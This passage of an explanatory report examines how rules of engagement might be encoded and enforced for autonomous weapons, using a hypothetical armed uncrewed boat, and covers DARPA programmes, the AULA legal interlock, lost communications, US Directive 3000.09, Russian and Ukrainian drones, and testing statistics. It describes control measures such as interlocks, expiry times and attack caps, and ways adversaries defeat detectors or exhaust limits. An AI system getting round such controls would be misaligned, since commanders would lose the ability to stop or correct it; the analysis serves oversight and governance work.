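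DARPA's call for proposals, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, describes a procedure in which a person enters a sentence or short passage and the software turns it into one or more logical expressions. People then test and correct these expressions. The logical language must support exceptions and priorities, and its explanations must make sense to people with no training in logic.

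An earlier system for banks illustrates the intended result. In DARPA's *Teaching AI what it should and shouldn't do* (September 2024), programme manager Benjamin Grosof describes how specialists slowly encoded financial regulations by hand. A compliance officer could then ask whether a transaction was legal and receive an answer with a plain-language proof and citations to the regulations. A navy lawyer could similarly ask whether the strait boat may fire at an attack boat half a nautical mile from the hospital ship. If the answer was yes, the proof would identify the faulty or missing rule before the boat left harbour.

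CODORD's targets are more modest than the vast reductions in cost and time described in its announcement. By the end of two years, software should generate 80% of the logical sentences that people eventually approve, and the answers should be at least as accurate as those from manual encoding. But the whole process may take as much labour as manual encoding, so a team could meet every target without saving any time. DARPA explains that the goal is feasibility. Even without saving time, the method would be useful if legal advisers could do work that now requires a logician.

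The programme was due to start in February 2025, which would put its end in early 2027. The results published so far concern civilian rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing. Models could answer directly or write a logic program for other software to run. The best score on 35 hard tax calculations was 44.4%, which OpenAI's o3 achieved by writing programs without worked examples. Adding examples lowered o3's score on those questions to 15.2%, but raised it from 18.5% to 90.8% on hard questions about baggage fees.

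Current models are stronger than the ones in that test, so the scores are weak evidence of the best that software can do now. The failures are more informative, because many wrong programs ran without an error message. A navy could not assume that its rules were correct just because the software accepted them.

*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj et al., 2026), a follow-up study, let models search the rules as needed instead of reading them all at once. This raised GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations from 30% to 60%, but lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 34% to 11%. If the boat's computer could run only a small model, that drop would be another reason to translate and check the rules ashore.

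Exceptions remain difficult even for a method built to handle them. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had language models turn written guidelines into logic programs in which some rules can override others, then use those programs to answer questions. The guidelines covered contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Performance rose by 11.84% overall. Over the strongest competing method, it rose by up to 13.2% on if-then statements but by no more than 5.5% on rules with exceptions.

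The method also discards any generated rule that does not compile and keeps the rest. That may be reasonable when answering a tax question, but on the strait boat it could delete the rule about surrendering crews and leave the permission to fire in place. A weapon's software should reject the whole set of rules if any rule fails to compile.

Rules of engagement contain terms such as "hostile intent" that no calculation defines. Stony Brook University's *CS Professor Joins DARPA Initiative to Use AI for Encoding Regulatory Language* quotes Brian Ulicny, who leads one of the CODORD projects, on the need to explain decisions "in ambiguous situations". An explanation would help a lawyer find the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to decide what the term means. Colonel Robert Gerbracht, a Marine who advises DARPA's director, sets a higher standard in DARPA's announcement, where he says he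 wants assurance that an AI would pass on his intent "in the spirit in which it was given".

### AULA and executable legal clauses

CODORD is for writing the rules, while the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in November 2026, is for enforcing them as a machine operates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system to an identified person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. Legal documents attached to the system would contain clauses that software can run. Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock would check the proposed action against these clauses, then allow it, deny it or refer it to a person.

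For military systems, the clauses would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A planner would write the plan as an ordinary operation order and pair its paragraphs with executable rules. The officer who approved the plan would be on record as having set the limits.

AULA distinguishes deterministic clauses from semantic ones. A deterministic clause, such as "do not fire after noon", always gives the same result for the same input. A semantic clause depends on a standard in ordinary language, such as whether a crew appears to be surrendering. The document names in advance the person, particular model or combination that will apply that standard. By default, the result of a semantic clause informs a decision but cannot authorise an action by itself.

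A commander could also require several officers to approve a certain class of attack. Each officer's interlock would hold part of a cryptographic credential and release it only after it had independently allowed the attack. The weapon could not attack until it had enough parts. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bank that requires two signatures for a large payment.

In the strait, however, requiring two officers to approve any shot near the hospital ship would amount to a ban, because the boat could not obtain their approval at sea. The officers could avoid the ban by approving the whole class of attacks before launch, but neither would have seen the vessel being attacked.

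AULA does provide for a lost communications link. In its invented exercise, a search and rescue drone flies through mountains with four clauses stored on a dedicated chip. The chip blocks any manoeuvre the clauses don't allow, with or without contact with the base, and the drone may act only within limits set in the plan. If the link is lost, an order to stop can't reach the drone until the link returns.

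This worked example describes a design and does not report a flight. Blycha and colleagues leave the use of AULA in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and describe their statements about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but results are not yet available. Blycha and colleagues also accept that judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer. If an officer approves an attack without considering it, AULA would record the approval but not prevent it.

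### The strait mission's legal rules

The table applies these ideas to the people and vessels in the strait. The default is that the boat may not fire.

| Encounter | Rule for the boat | What a map, clock or list can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack boat | May fire after two warnings if no prohibition applies | Whether it is inside the area, before noon and on the list of enemy types; how many warnings it has received | Whether it really is that type; whether the expected civilian harm is excessive |
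| Fishing boat | Must not fire | Whether its name is on a register; whether it is in known fishing grounds | Whether its crew has joined the fighting |
| Hospital ship | Must not fire at it, or at anything within one nautical mile | Its name, description and position | Whether an enemy is misusing it |
| Surrendering crew | Must not fire, even if the boat had permission a moment earlier | Whether the crew has made an agreed signal, if the boat can detect it | Whether the crew is giving up, escaping or preparing to attack |

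Hospital ships are the easiest case. The Second Geneva Convention requires a state to notify the other side of a hospital ship's name and description before using it, so the navy can put the ship on a list of protected ships. The ship can lose its protection only if the enemy misuses it and ignores a warning. The navy can leave this exception out, which makes its rule simpler and stricter than the law. A person can deal with any suspected misuse after the mission.

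A surrendering crew is the hardest case to encode. Before the mission, the navy could broadcast a procedure for surrender, such as stopping the engines, raising a white flag and moving to the bow. This would turn part of the judgement into a checklist. But a crew that had not heard the broadcast, or had nothing white to raise, would still be entitled to surrender. An attack boat with a failed engine might also appear to have surrendered while its gunner was taking aim.

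Even the simple entries depend on the boat's sensors. The boat can tell from a clock that it is 10:00, but it can use a list of enemy types only if it can match the vessel in front of it to the right type. Ships also broadcast their names and positions by radio, but an enemy can falsify those signals.

### Can software tell who is a lawful target?

One objection to encoding distinction is that a person's legal status can depend on conduct and context, which cannot be reduced to a list of visible features. A fishing crew may carry rifles for protection against pirates. The rifles do not make the crew a lawful target, but using them to help an attack boat could. A camera might detect the rifles without providing evidence of their purpose.

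The objection is strongest for civilians who may have joined the fighting and for people who may be trying to leave it. It is weaker for purpose-built naval attack craft, so the Red Cross recommendation to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would make the encoding easier. That limit would not help with surrender, since a naval crew can surrender too.

More capable software could do better. A model that follows a vessel for 20 minutes can use more context than one that labels a single image, and might detect that the men with rifles are also hauling in nets. But the navy would have to test this ability on the cases that matter, and few recordings exist of crews surrendering to uncrewed boats.

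### Can software weigh civilian harm?

Proportionality is a different problem because even perfect information would not settle it. Suppose a shot at an attack boat has a 10% chance of killing all four people on a fishing boat behind it, an average of 0.4 deaths. Holding fire raises the chance of losing a supply ship by five percentage points. Software can calculate both figures, but the law provides no rate for converting one into the other.

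People disagree about how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the United Nations war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It proposed the standard of a reasonable military commander, which identifies whose judgement counts but provides no formula for weighing the two.

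The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes the "easy" proportionality problem of how to reduce harm by choosing a weapon and aiming point from the "hard" problem of whether the military advantage justifies the harm that remains. The ethical governor searches for a weapon and aiming point that reduce harm, but it determines whether the remaining harm is justified by looking up an answer that someone has already put in a table.

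A defender of the governor could reply that armed forces already use numbers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the Secretary of Defense's approval for strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians. That threshold determined who had to make the decision, and a strike expected to kill 29 could still be unlawful. A number in the strait boat's order would have to be more than an approval threshold, since nobody senior would be available to consider the cases above it.

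The navy could avoid most of this by setting the number at zero, so that the boat never fires when it detects a civilian vessel within the danger area. This rule is much stricter than the law, but a computer can apply it. The commander would still have to choose the size of the danger area and accept that the rule protects only the civilians the boat detects.

### Correct rules and wrong facts

A correct rule does not help if the boat's information is wrong. For example, if fog hides a surrendering crew's white flag, the software does not apply r3, and the permission in r2 still applies.

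Even highly accurate software can be wrong about many of the vessels it flags as attack boats. Suppose three attack boats and 60 fishing boats pass through the strait, and the boat's software correctly recognises 99% of each kind. On average, it would flag 2.97 attack boats and 0.6 fishing boats as attack boats, so about one flagged vessel in six would be a fishing boat.

This affects the certainty threshold in a design like the ethical governor. If engineers calibrated the software with equal numbers of fishing boats and attack boats, it might report 99% certainty when the true figure in the strait was 83%. The governor would compare the wrong number with the threshold and let the attack proceed. Further evidence, such as an unanswered warning, should raise the true figure, but a fisherman with a broken radio or a loud engine might not hear the warning.

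### Avoiding the hard cases

Supporters of encoded rules can accept much of this and argue for using the weapons only where hard cases are rare, such as on the open ocean. The navy could try to make the strait more like the open ocean by asking fishermen to stay ashore for six hours. That would put fewer civilians at risk, but it would not make the remaining vessels lawful targets, because a fisherman who misses or disregards the notice is still a civilian. An enemy could also create hard cases on purpose by sending attack boats among the fishing fleet.

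Another reply is to let the software use legal rules only to forbid attacks, never to authorise them. A mistake in such a rule might block a lawful attack but could not start an unlawful one. AULA applies a version of this to components that learn from officers' past decisions. These components may narrow a system's authority or request another approval, but they cannot extend that authority beyond what the system's legal documents confer.

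This works best when a person proposes the attack and the software acts as an extra check. On the strait boat, other software has to propose the attack, and the prohibitions stop only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. The law also requires some positive acts, such as taking all possible measures to search for the shipwrecked after a battle at sea. A legal component that could only block actions would not help survivors, so the navy would need a separate rule requiring the boat to drop a life raft or to report their position as soon as it regained contact.

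The navy could also program the boat to hold its fire whenever a target's classification is uncertain. Additional Protocol I already requires people to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt. An uncrewed boat can wait longer before firing because it has no crew to protect, although the convoy's sailors would bear some of the risk. But the rule works only if the boat can detect when a classification is uncertain. In 2003, a Patriot system presented a friendly Tornado as a missile, and the rule would not have prevented the shootdown unless something had marked the classification as uncertain.

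A stricter threshold would also require much better software. With three attack boats among 60 fishing boats, a flagged vessel would have a 99% chance of being an attack boat only if the software misidentified no more than about one fishing boat in 2,000 as an attack boat. At the original error rate of one in 100, a correctly calibrated armed boat with no other evidence would never reach that threshold, so it would not fire on the real attack boats either.

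## When the link is lost or the situation changes

The strait boat passes out of radio range at 06:00, carrying the order its commander confirmed in harbour. Until noon, nobody can correct that order or stop the gun. The commander has to rely on preset limits instead of an operator, and must also decide beforehand what the boat will do if its information becomes unreliable.

### Limits in place of an operator

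Limits on a weapon can restrict how many mistakes it can make, although they don't detect mistakes. In its draft *Rolling text* (2025), the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) recommends that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.

The longer the weapon is active, the more civilian boats it is likely to flag by mistake. If 60 fishing boats arrive every six hours and the software has an error rate of one in 100, it would wrongly flag an average of 0.6 boats during the six-hour mission and 7.2 during a three-day patrol. A time limit reduces these errors, but if the convoy runs 40 minutes late, the gun locks at noon while the last supply ships are still in the strait.

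A boundary keeps the gun away from the pier and the main fishing grounds, though attackers can wait just outside it. The boat also has to determine its position, and an enemy who jams its radio may jam satellite navigation too. If its position estimate could be off by half a nautical mile, the boat should not fire within that distance of the boundary.

A limit on the number of attacks is the best protection against a systematic fault because, unlike a limit on target type, it doesn't depend on the software's ability to recognise targets. If the software mistakes fishing boats for targets, a boat with 20 munitions and a cap of three attacks can hit at most three of them. Slowing the boat to three attacks an hour would help a supervisor who needed time to react, but with nobody watching it would still allow 18 attacks in six hours. However, an enemy who guessed the cap could exhaust it by sending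 three cheap decoys ahead of the real attack.

Navies have used limits of this kind for more than a century. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Under a 1996 protocol on landmines, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A cut-off can fail like any other part, so the navy would need to know how often the lock on its gun fails.

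The UN draft also recommends that states make sure people can deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The strait boat could therefore meet the recommendation with an automatic lock alone. Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, so the boat could not extend its patrol on its own for a late convoy. If the commander wants to allow an extra hour, the order has to include it from the start.

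None of this is binding yet. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

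### Continue, hold fire, withdraw or become inactive

Silence is normal for the strait boat, so it doesn't indicate that anything has changed. But when a supervised boat loses its link, the cause could be jamming, a broken aerial or an attack on headquarters.

If the supervised boat holds fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. If it continues as before, jamming cuts off the only person who could stop it when it malfunctions, so the enemy can change a weapon with a person on the loop into one with the person out of the loop. One compromise is to let the boat finish attacks that the operator has already approved but start no new ones.

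The main responses have different costs in the strait:

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The convoy keeps its escort | Faults and outdated orders go uncorrected until noon |
| Hold fire | No new wrong attacks, and the boat can still warn vessels and block their path | An armed crew that ignores the warnings can reach the convoy |
| Withdraw | People can inspect the boat and give it new orders | The strait has no escort while the boat is away |
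| Become inactive | The gun cannot fire, even if the software fails | The boat drifts in a shipping channel, where the enemy can seize it |

Holding fire is the easiest response to reverse, so it works well when there is doubt about a single vessel. The boat can leave that vessel alone and keep patrolling. If fog obscures the cameras or the boat loses track of its position, there is doubt about every vessel, so the gun should stay locked until the problem clears.

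If the nearest place with a working link is 15 nautical miles away and the boat makes 20 knots, withdrawing there and returning takes 90 minutes, a quarter of the mission. That is a lot of time to lose to a passing fog bank, but it is reasonable if a damaged gun might fire in the wrong direction.

Becoming inactive is appropriate when the order ends or an enemy crew climbs aboard. The boat could lock its gun and erase its orders but keep its engine and lights on, so that it does not become a hazard to shipping. Blowing itself up would keep it out of enemy hands, but could kill a fisherman who had come to offer help.

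A silent boat that stops fighting also creates a danger for its own side. The convoy's captains may enter the strait believing they have an escort, when the boat's gun has been locked since 08:30. The boat could warn them with a flare or coloured light, but the enemy would see it too. The planners could reduce this problem by having the convoy wait at the entrance until its captains see a signal that the boat is working.

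### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the January 2023 text of the US directive, still the latest public version, the Department of Defense must have sufficient confidence that its weapons will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

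The strait boat cannot get operator input, so it would have to break off. If two warnings and a shot take four minutes, a boat that begins the sequence at 11:58 must abandon it at noon with an attacker still approaching. A better order would forbid the boat to begin after 11:56 and inform the convoy's captains that their protection ends at that time.

The directive sets no maximum in hours or nautical miles. The limit depends on the commander's intention, so a patrol of several months across an ocean could comply if the commander intended it. The clause also doesn't mention a cap on the number of attacks, though "operational constraints" could include one. The UN draft is more specific on this point, but it also lets the state using the weapon set the numbers.

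The directive has no separate rule for lost communications. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, not seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon may therefore keep attacking after it loses contact, provided the risk stays acceptable. Losing contact would not count as a failure for a boat designed to work without a link, because the boat would have lost no function it was meant to have.

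The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and attack targets that a person had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive does not radically alter the old policy, and the practical change here may be small. A weapon that began choosing its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it could not use the approval route for purely semi-autonomous weapons. But engineers now have to work out from the definitions what the old rule stated plainly.

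The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody ashore could do this to the strait boat. A simple onboard device, separate from the targeting software, could cut power to the gun at noon, outside the boundary or after the third attack, but it could not detect whether those three attacks had hit the right vessels.

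### How an order goes out of date

An order can be lawful and well written at 06:00 and wrong by 10:00. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *k* per hour. The chance of at least one change within *t* hours is:

> 1 − exp(−*kt*)

If *k* is 0.05, or one change every 20 hours on average, the chance of at least one change is about 5% after one hour, 26% after six and 70% after 24. This rate is hypothetical. To keep the chance below 10% at this rate, a commander would have to let the order expire after about two hours.

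The formula gives the chance that something relevant has changed, not the chance of a wrongful attack. For an attack to be wrongful, the boat also has to meet a target while its order is out of date. At the same rate, the boat would spend an average of 49 minutes of its six hours under an outdated order. One update at 09:00 would reduce this to 26 minutes. If the boat had to leave the strait for 90 minutes to collect the update, the reduction would hardly justify the trip. A small drone that flew out and delivered the message at short range would be better, if it could get through.

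Changes in war are seldom spread evenly over time, because fighting causes them. Once the boat has fired, there may be survivors in the water, rescuers on their way and crews who want to surrender. If the boat first fires at 09:00 and the rate of relevant changes then rises tenfold, the chance of at least one by noon is 81%. The order therefore becomes less reliable just after the boat starts to act on it, which is a reason to make the boat stop and reassess the area after each attack.

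The boat could detect some of these changes itself. A crew raising a white flag and an unexpected ferry full of evacuees are both visible in clear weather, and the order can require the boat to hold fire in either case. It can also require the gun to lock when traffic is heavier than in any of the tests, even if the software cannot identify the additional vessels.

A ceasefire is harder to detect, because an enemy boat looks the same before and after two governments sign an agreement. The boat may even come closer than usual if its crew thinks the fighting is over. A weapon that has lost its link also cannot detect that an order has been withdrawn, for example because the commander has learned that the "attack boats" belong to a neutral coastguard, or because the government has tightened its rules of engagement to calm a crisis.

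A broadcast recall could reach the boat if its receiver still worked, but the enemy could block or fake the broadcast. People can also mistake a genuine message for a fake. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, thought the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender in 1945 were enemy tricks, and he kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until his former commander relieved him in person in 1974. A coded signal can show a machine that a recall is genuine, but only if the signal arrives.

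The navy could instead make the boat's permission to fire depend on a signal received every half hour. A ceasefire would then take effect within 30 minutes even if nobody could send a recall. But jamming would disarm the boat, and in a strait with no link the permission would lapse half an hour into the mission.

The commander's best remaining tool is the expiry time. If truce talks are due to end at 10:00, the order should expire at 10:00, even though the convoy needs protection until noon. That leaves two hours to cover by other means, such as a crewed patrol vessel or a later sailing. The expiry time should be based on when the order is likely to become wrong, rather than on fuel or the convoy's timetable.

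### Onboard autonomy in Ukraine

Jamming has made these choices urgent in Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and most of them need a continuous link to a person who flies them, identifies targets and fires. If jamming, distance or terrain breaks the link, most crash or drift off course.

Ukrainian developers have mainly automated parts of the operator's job. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that recognises targets in drone footage, tracks them and helps with navigation, including over the "last mile" to the target. Often, the operator picks out a vehicle while the picture is clear, and the software keeps the drone heading for it if jamming cuts the link during the final approach. CSIS found that these systems typically do not find, select and attack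 targets independently. Under the American definition, a drone that continues towards a vehicle its operator has chosen is semi-autonomous.

With this use of autonomy, an order has little time to go out of date. At the illustrative rate of 0.05 changes per hour, the chance of a relevant change during a one-minute approach is less than 0.1%. Conditions at a front line may well change faster, but even at 20 times that rate the chance would be below 2%. A civilian car, for example, could still pull alongside in that minute, but the operator's judgement is far more recent than the strait commander's would be at 11:00.

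Some Russian drones seem to work in a similar way. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* quotes the operator, but also reports that Ukrainian specialists doubted whether the software had guided one widely credited strike on a naval drone. They thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

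Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was more sceptical. It found in 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian drones using machine learning still needed an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target, and generally needed some communication.

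Two CSIS statements about the V2U are hard to reconcile. *Defining Autonomy* states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" ("edge" means on board the machine), but later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both can be true only if the first statement applies a stricter test, in which the machine receives only a goal. A drone could fail that test and still select and attack targets without an operator.

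The longer CSIS study of Russia's drone industry has better evidence. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2U drones found computers powerful enough to run recognition software, but not the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. Observers had also seen the drones fly through jammed areas, select targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings.

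However, Calibre Defence reports that Ukrainian intelligence indicates an operator can fly the V2U over a mobile phone network and attack a target manually. The two accounts may describe different versions, since Russia has kept changing the design. If so, whether a person could intervene depends on which version flew, and the use of a V2U alone does not prove that an attack was autonomous.

The missing radio parts show that nobody could control those drones after launch, but a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no radio either, so this doesn't establish that the drones chose their own targets. That conclusion depends on the software and the observed behaviour, and much of the evidence comes from one side in the war. Even so, the different kinds of evidence agree that Russia has probably used a weapon that is autonomous by the American definition, although it may fall far short of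 the flexible subordinate that the stricter test describes.

The V2U can probably distinguish some targets more reliably than others. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easy to recognise because they look unlike anything else nearby. But both armies use civilian vehicles to reach the front, and a drone could hardly tell a soldier's van from a farmer's unless it saw people in uniform getting in. The strait boat has the same difficulty with fishing boats. CSIS reports that Russia has kept deploying the V2U and changing its design despite civilian casualties.

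Less is publicly known about the limits Russia sets on the V2U drone's search. Its design limits it to one attack, like the Harpy. But if its operators receive no video, they may not learn of a mistake before they launch the next drone.

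## Testing, approval and responsibility

Nobody can watch the strait boat carry out its order, so the navy has to judge beforehand, mainly from tests, how far to trust it. The test results also matter after a wrong attack, because a commander's responsibility depends heavily on what he or she knew, or should have known, about the boat.

### Proof, simulation and trials at sea

Engineers can prove some properties of an encoded order. If the firing rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts, a program can check every combination to confirm that the gun stays locked whenever a hospital ship is within a nautical mile. Sea trials could not establish this as firmly. But if the recognition software classifies the hospital ship as a tanker, the gun can still unlock without violating the rule.

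Nobody can prove the recognition software correct in the same way, because nobody can define in advance every image that shows a hospital ship. Engineers have to measure how often the software fails instead.

Simulation is quick and endangers no one. A computer might run 30,000 patrols in a night, with different weather, traffic and enemy tactics. These runs are good for finding failures, but they don't reliably show how common those failures are, since simulated spray on a camera lens may look nothing like real spray. Engineers can check the simulator by having it predict the results of sea trials beforehand. If it predicts two misclassified fishing boats per hundred at dusk and the trials produce nine, the simulated patrols are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in the strait.

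### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the boat meets 300 fishing boats in independent trials at sea and attacks none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

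A boat that wrongly attacked one fishing boat in 100 would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. If a boat passes them all, the navy can rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but it can't tell whether the true rate is just below 1% or one in a million. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of clean trials, gives nearly the same limit.

Lower limits need many more trials, and a single failure raises the number further:

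| Highest failure rate compatible with the results, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A 1% failure rate is high for this mission. If 60 fishing boats pass through the strait in six hours, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 45%. To show with the same confidence that the chance of a wrong attack during a mission is below 1%, the navy would need about 17,900 encounters without a wrong attack, or about 300 complete missions. At one mission a day, that would take ten months.

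The trials also have to be independent. If the navy holds 30 encounters a day for ten days, the encounters on one day share light, waves and perhaps the same borrowed fishing boats. If results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 44 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 7%.

### An opponent who adapts

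An enemy will try to make the mission unlike the trials. Suppose the 300 trials cover ten conditions, such as fog, low sun and heavy traffic, with 30 encounters in each. Thirty encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% in that condition. If the enemy can choose when to attack, the 9.5% limit is more relevant than the overall 1%. The trials set no limit on the failure rate in conditions they did not include.

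The US directive on autonomy in weapons requires tests to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Deveraux calls the directive's testing standards stringent. A story in Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) illustrates why the adversary matters. Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a system to detect people by having a team of Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

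For the strait, the navy could give some sailors a few fast boats and a month to defeat the uncrewed boat, and let them see the results of each attempt. They might discover that it never fires within a nautical mile of the hospital ship, and then use that ship as a shield as they approach the convoy. They might also chase a fishing boat towards the convoy to see whether the uncrewed boat fires on it.

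If the sailors succeed in five of 40 attempts, they have found up to five weaknesses to fix. Their 12.5% success rate isn't the boat's general failure rate, because they were looking for weaknesses. A different team should then test the repaired boat, since the first team may keep using tricks it already knows.

### Testing again after a change

Once a system's software has been repaired, the earlier trials no longer match the version in use. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain why this problem is especially hard with machine learning. Militaries have good reason to retrain a model on recent data from the war zone, but small changes to the data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing a version can also take longer than developing the next one. If 300 test missions take ten months and a new version arrives every month, each version is replaced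 before its trials are complete.

Repeated attempts can also make a poor system look good. If the true failure rate is 1% and no repair changes it, each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and the chance that at least one of ten versions does so is about 40%. A navy needs the record of every series of trials, including those that developers abandoned, because seeing only the successful series would mislead it.

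Regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check whether a change has broken anything, can save much of the work. Engineers could replay 10,000 recorded encounters to the old and new versions and examine only the 40 in which the two disagree. This will not reveal mistakes that both versions make, and the vessels in a recording cannot react to what the boat does. Engineers can also keep the firing rule and the gun lock in a separate program that retraining cannot alter. The proof about the hospital ship would then still hold, and only the recognition software would need new trials.

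The 2023 directive requires new testing after changes to a weapon's operating state, including changes caused by machine learning. A variant needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The directive lets officials decide what counts as substantial, and they would have to decide often if a weapon were retrained monthly.

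### ASIMOV and military values

A failure rate is easiest to measure when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. DARPA's ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) programme also covers situations in which the right action is less obvious. The programme, which does not build weapons, is meant to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it according to military values.

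In December 2024 DARPA announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab and the University of New South Wales. Some of the work uses simulated environments that researchers can make harder step by step. One contractor, CoVar, represents a scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relations between them, and calculates a score for the ethical challenge.

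In the strait, a lone attack boat on open water would score low. A fishing boat behind it would raise the score, and a white flag on its deck would raise it further. If results showed that the uncrewed boat acted correctly in 99% of the easiest cases but only 60% of the hardest, the commander would know where to stop relying on it, which a single average would not show.

However, the benchmark needs a correct answer for each case, and officers may disagree about proportionality. Researchers could record the range of officers' answers and check whether the machine's choice falls inside it. That would detect choices no officer would make, but a choice inside the range could still be unlawful. Several of the contractors sell weapons, so there is also a conflict of interest to manage.

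ASIMOV's public results so far seem to be methods and prototypes. No scores for a fielded weapon appear to be public, so a commander cannot yet use the programme to judge whether a particular boat is fit for a particular strait.

### Legal review of new weapons

Test results are also the main evidence for a weapons review, a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton.

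A known error rate doesn't necessarily make a weapon unlawful. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), US Army lawyer Miller argues that false alarms make a weapon inherently indiscriminate only if they are so common that a commander could not direct it at a military target under any battlefield conditions. Less frequent false alarms restrict where and when the weapon may be used. Reviewers might therefore approve the strait boat for open water but forbid its use among fishing fleets.

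Reviewing an autonomous weapon is hard to separate from reviewing its orders. A rifle stays the same whatever its owner is ordered to do, but if the navy gives its boat a new definition of "attack boat", the boat will attack different vessels, even with the same hull, gun and software. Lawyers could sensibly review the boat together with the range of orders it accepts, then check each mission's order against that range. An order outside the range, such as one for a week-long patrol, would go back to the lawyers for review.

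American weapons of this kind go through three processes. The law-of-war review determines whether the weapon has any lawful use, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 checks whether it meets the Defense Department's policy on autonomy, and test and evaluation establishes what it can do. Wood and Hamilton point out that all three draw on the same evidence. If a review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, developers who have to fix a defect may also have to rework every version built on it.

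They propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. A firm could consult them when it chose, and review would continue throughout development instead of coming only at the end. An adviser might point out in the first month that the strait boat has no way to recognise a surrender, while that is still easy to fix.

Wood and Hamilton themselves say the idea is "no silver bullet". It should save time, mostly by preventing late surprises, but it would not reduce the number of trials needed to show a low failure rate. Firms would decide when to ask for advice, so those that need it most might not seek it. An adviser who has worked on a design for two years may also struggle to see its faults, so the people who give final approval should not be those who helped develop it.

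### What US policy requires

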